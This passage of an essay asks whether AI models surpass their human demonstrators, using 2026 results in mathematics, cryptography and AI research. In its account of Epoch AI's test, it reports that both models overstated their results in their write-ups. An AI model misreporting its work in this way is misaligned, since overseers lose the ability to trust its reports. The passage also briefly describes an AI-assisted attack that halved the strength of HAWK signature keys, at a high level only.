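Some of the answers contradicted expert opinion. Multiplying two n × n tables by the school method takes n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in the late 1960s, and later methods reached about 2.37. OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in its October release and in November released a proof that no method can do better. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the lowest possible exponent was 2. He had expected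 proving any limit above 2 to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

A model that gave the experts' most common answer would have said 2, just as a vote among weak chess players picks the losing move when most of them fall for a trap. OpenAI's model therefore did something that no vote among its demonstrators could have done.

### A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed, concerns equations of the form

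xᵢ − xⱼ = bᵢⱼ (mod p),

where "mod p" means that only the remainder after division by p counts. Suppose that some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations. The conjecture says that, for a large enough p, finding values that satisfy even 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. It implies that for many practical optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard too.

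If all the equations could hold at once, the problem would be easy. We could choose a value for one variable, and each equation would give the value of another. But if 1% of the equations are wrong, a chain of 100 equations is free of errors only 37% of the time, and a chain of 500 less than 1% of the time.

To prove that such a problem is hard, researchers translate another hard problem into it. They use a code to write each possible answer to a part of the original problem as a long string of entries. The equations then compare pairs of entries to test whether the string is valid. A noise test compares the entries at one position and at a slightly altered position. Valid strings should nearly always pass.

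The difficulty is easiest to see in codes made of zeros and ones. The Hadamard code has one entry for every string x of the same length as the message. The entry records whether the number of positions where both x and the message have a one is odd or even. If the message contains 50 ones and the test flips each bit of x with probability 1%, the entry changes 32% of the time, so even a valid codeword often fails the test.

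The long code has one entry for every rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each possible message. Each entry is the value its rule assigns to the actual message. Randomly changing 1% of a rule's assignments changes the entry only 1% of the time, so valid strings pass. However, the long code needs 2¹⁰²⁴ entries for a ten-bit message, while the Hadamard code needs 1,024. Researchers had tried to prove the conjecture with both codes, without success.

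OpenAI's proof uses neither. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, gave her first reaction in text messages to her husband, Scott Aaronson. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her description of "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by a recursive construction unlike anything she knew. She also found OpenAI's paper so badly written that she needed an AI model to help her read it.

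She then spent weeks studying the proof with Khot, other specialists and GPT-6 Astra. By November she could explain the construction in a three-hour lecture. In her abstract, which appears in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026), she calls the innovation "Hadamard with a noise test". The code is to some extent a combination of two familiar ideas, but specialists had known both for years without finding a code that joined them in the way the proof needed. Finding one was harder than answering the two-step questions in Abreu and colleagues' experiment, where each step was a fact that some expert had already written down.

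In some cases, AI's lead over human mathematicians may amount to a few years of work. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof. Aaronson thinks that people would very probably have proved one of his conjectures about quantum computing within some years if an AI had not done so first.

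### Known techniques in new arrangements

Other results rely more on existing techniques. The blogger vzocca argues in *A Discovery by Accident?* that every technique in the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture was already known and that the model's only original contribution was combining them. Quanta Magazine notes that the disproof used ideas from a distant field. This is Cunningham's interpolation on a large scale, combining knowledge from specialists who rarely work together.

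The prime number results fall somewhere in between. Mathematicians have a good formula for the number of primes up to x, and if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the formula's error is never much larger than √x. In October, OpenAI's model proved a weaker limit of roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, the two limits are about 10⁸ and 10¹⁴. According to Leech and colleagues, the 199-page paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

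Alpöge and Claude produced the full proof together in November. In his announcement, Alpöge says it began with a simple setting that combined two quite different ideas, one of them itself new. He guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the Riemann hypothesis. The argument builds on Sergei Stepanov's proof of a similar statement about polynomials, which uses a property called multiplicity that is hard to find among whole numbers. Claude suggested replacing multiplicity with an enormous chain of theta lifts, an existing technique for moving between different families of symmetric functions. Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

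This makes it hard to say which demonstrator Claude exceeded. Alpöge supplied the direction, and Claude came up with steps that astonished him. Neither had a proof alone, but together they found one, which no mathematician had publicly done in more than 150 years.

Someone may have already proved the result privately. On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a draft proof by Alessandro Masullo in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). Masullo wrote it without AI, and a colleague had been checking it for months. If the draft is correct, Claude still exceeded the people whose published work it had learned from, but not every person alive. The ceiling claim is about exceeding one's demonstrators, which is slightly different from being first in the world.

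HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic then reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For a key with 128 bits of strength, this would cut an attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

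The attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, quotes a prompt to the model that included the words "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". A person therefore chose the target and told the model not to settle for an easy result, but the reviewers had missed the weakness.

Some of the new machine results also build on each other, as improvements did in the programming contests. Leech and colleagues report that one October proof depends on two others from the same release, and that four other papers in that release cite the result on prime numbers. The November proof about multiplying tables matched a method from October.

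### Where models extended human methods or fell short

AI-assisted searches for elliptic curves of high rank have so far set records but produced no new method. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how rich its solutions in fractions are. Between August and November 2026, the searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. They used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 (Quanta Magazine, *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, 2026). The searches meet the super-strong standard because nobody had found these curves before, though they did so by extending a human method. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit.

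Models did worse when Epoch AI, a research group, asked them to invent a way of training AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether two models could match a recent human method they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether models can invent one.

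Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used a less clear-cut test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents two questions that researchers had investigated in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

By contrast, models have become very good at deciding which experiment to run next. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 experts. Opus 5.5 designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempt on each task. The comparison resembles Cunningham's super-strong standard, but it measures efficiency and covers only 24 experts.

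Jaffe and Sherburn found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models would have matched the best expert attempts only about four months before Opus 5.5, so Epoch AI's result may soon be out of date. Even so, the two findings are compatible, because choosing experiments well within a given task is different from coming up with the idea that makes a new method work.

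### What separates the successes from the failures

| Case | How people judge a result | Reported cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October's open problems | Proof checker for 42%, mathematicians for the rest | Very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result | Progress on 372 of about 4,000 |
| HAWK | Cryptographers examine the attack | About $100,000 | An attack that two years of review had missed |
| Elliptic curves | Calculation | – | New records with a known technique |
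| New training method | Running experiments | Thousands of dollars | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
| Unpublished research questions | The original researchers' judgement | – | Both results rejected |

A reliable verifier clearly helps. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired 14 others. But six weeks later, Aaronson (2026) observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a certificate from the proof checker Lean, while several without one had failed. The Riemann proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code, too long for anyone to check by reading. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several different checking programs.

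However, a verifier is not enough to produce a new method. Calculation can confirm that a curve has a certain number of independent solutions, but the searches for such curves still relied on Elkies' technique. Epoch AI's models could measure whether a training method worked but did not find a good one.

The cost of an attempt matters because most attempts fail. If OpenAI's unsuccessful attempts used as much computing as its successful ones, each success cost about 11 times as much as an attempt, or very roughly $1,000 to $11,000, which is cheap for a result that mathematicians wanted. But if only one idea in 1,000 led to a better training method, and each idea cost $100 to test, a budget of $5,000 would pay for 50 tests and give only a 5% chance of finding a good idea. A success would cost $100,000 on average, about as much as the attack on HAWK.

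An attempt is presumably less likely to succeed the further it has to depart from known methods, but this doesn't explain the whole pattern. The Unique Games proof needed a construction that surprised a specialist, while people had already invented the training method in Epoch AI's test.

Much of the contrast also comes from how researchers report their results. OpenAI could publish its 372 successes out of about 4,000 attempts, while Kirgis and colleagues reported on both of their questions. If their agents had succeeded as often as OpenAI's model did in mathematics, there would still have been an 82% chance that both attempts failed. Similarly, OpenAI released ten results in August that cost less than $2,000 each to produce, but Willison points out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

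The models also differed. The October proofs came from an unreleased model, while Epoch AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. No published comparison has tested the same model on hundreds of problems each in mathematics and AI research, with an equal budget for each. Until someone runs one, the best explanation is that mathematics allows many attempts that each take few resources, and makes successes easy to keep. There is little evidence for a deeper difference, such as an inability to invent methods outside mathematics.

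### How much of this is imitation

The developers have disclosed little about how they trained these models. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that an internal frontier model produced the October results, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning on ten problems. According to Leech and colleagues, these are also the only ten with prompts. OpenAI's announcement does not describe the training data or the amount of reinforcement learning. Alpöge's announcement explains his mathematics but not how Anthropic trained Claude.

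OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* adds that the company evaluates its models on open research problems during development. Unsolved problems are therefore already part of how OpenAI develops its models, although evaluating a model on them is not the same as training it on them.

OpenAI's researchers said slightly more about an earlier model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In an interview with Scientific American, two of them described using reinforcement learning and increasing the time the model could think from minutes to hours. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had used the same reinforcement learning system for other products, but had not disclosed the model's design, data or costs. Its successors probably rely on these methods at least as much.

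Credit is even harder to assign when a model runs with another company's software. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved Aaronson's conjecture about quantum computing by running its own research software on an internal Claude model. Aaronson says he doesn't know how much the software contributed.

Undisclosed data also make it hard to know who the demonstrators were. In September, an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that the equations for a moving fluid can break down in finite time. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related problems for almost a year and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

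*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI began work after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and that its agents finished about 88 hours later. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his sessions and says he got no answer. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not access the two men's private data. However, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company at first could not rule out that anonymised data from the men's use of Codex had helped improve its models.

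There is no evidence that the model learned from their drafts. If it had, two of its demonstrators would have known much of the argument, and the result would be weaker evidence of discovery. The same difficulty arises if a model trained on old books has seen a stray footnote about relativity. Even the rumours were useful, since OpenAI learned from them that the problems were worth attempting.

Imitation clearly contributed to these proofs, since Stepanov's argument, theta lifts and the Hadamard code all come from human mathematics. But the published accounts do not show whether a base model could have produced any of the proofs. One test would be to measure the base model's pass@k on the same problems, with a very large k and a proof checker to judge the attempts. If the base model found some of the proofs, later training would mainly have reduced the number of attempts needed to find them.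 Failure would be less informative, because even a small chance of error at each step makes a very long proof almost impossible to complete.
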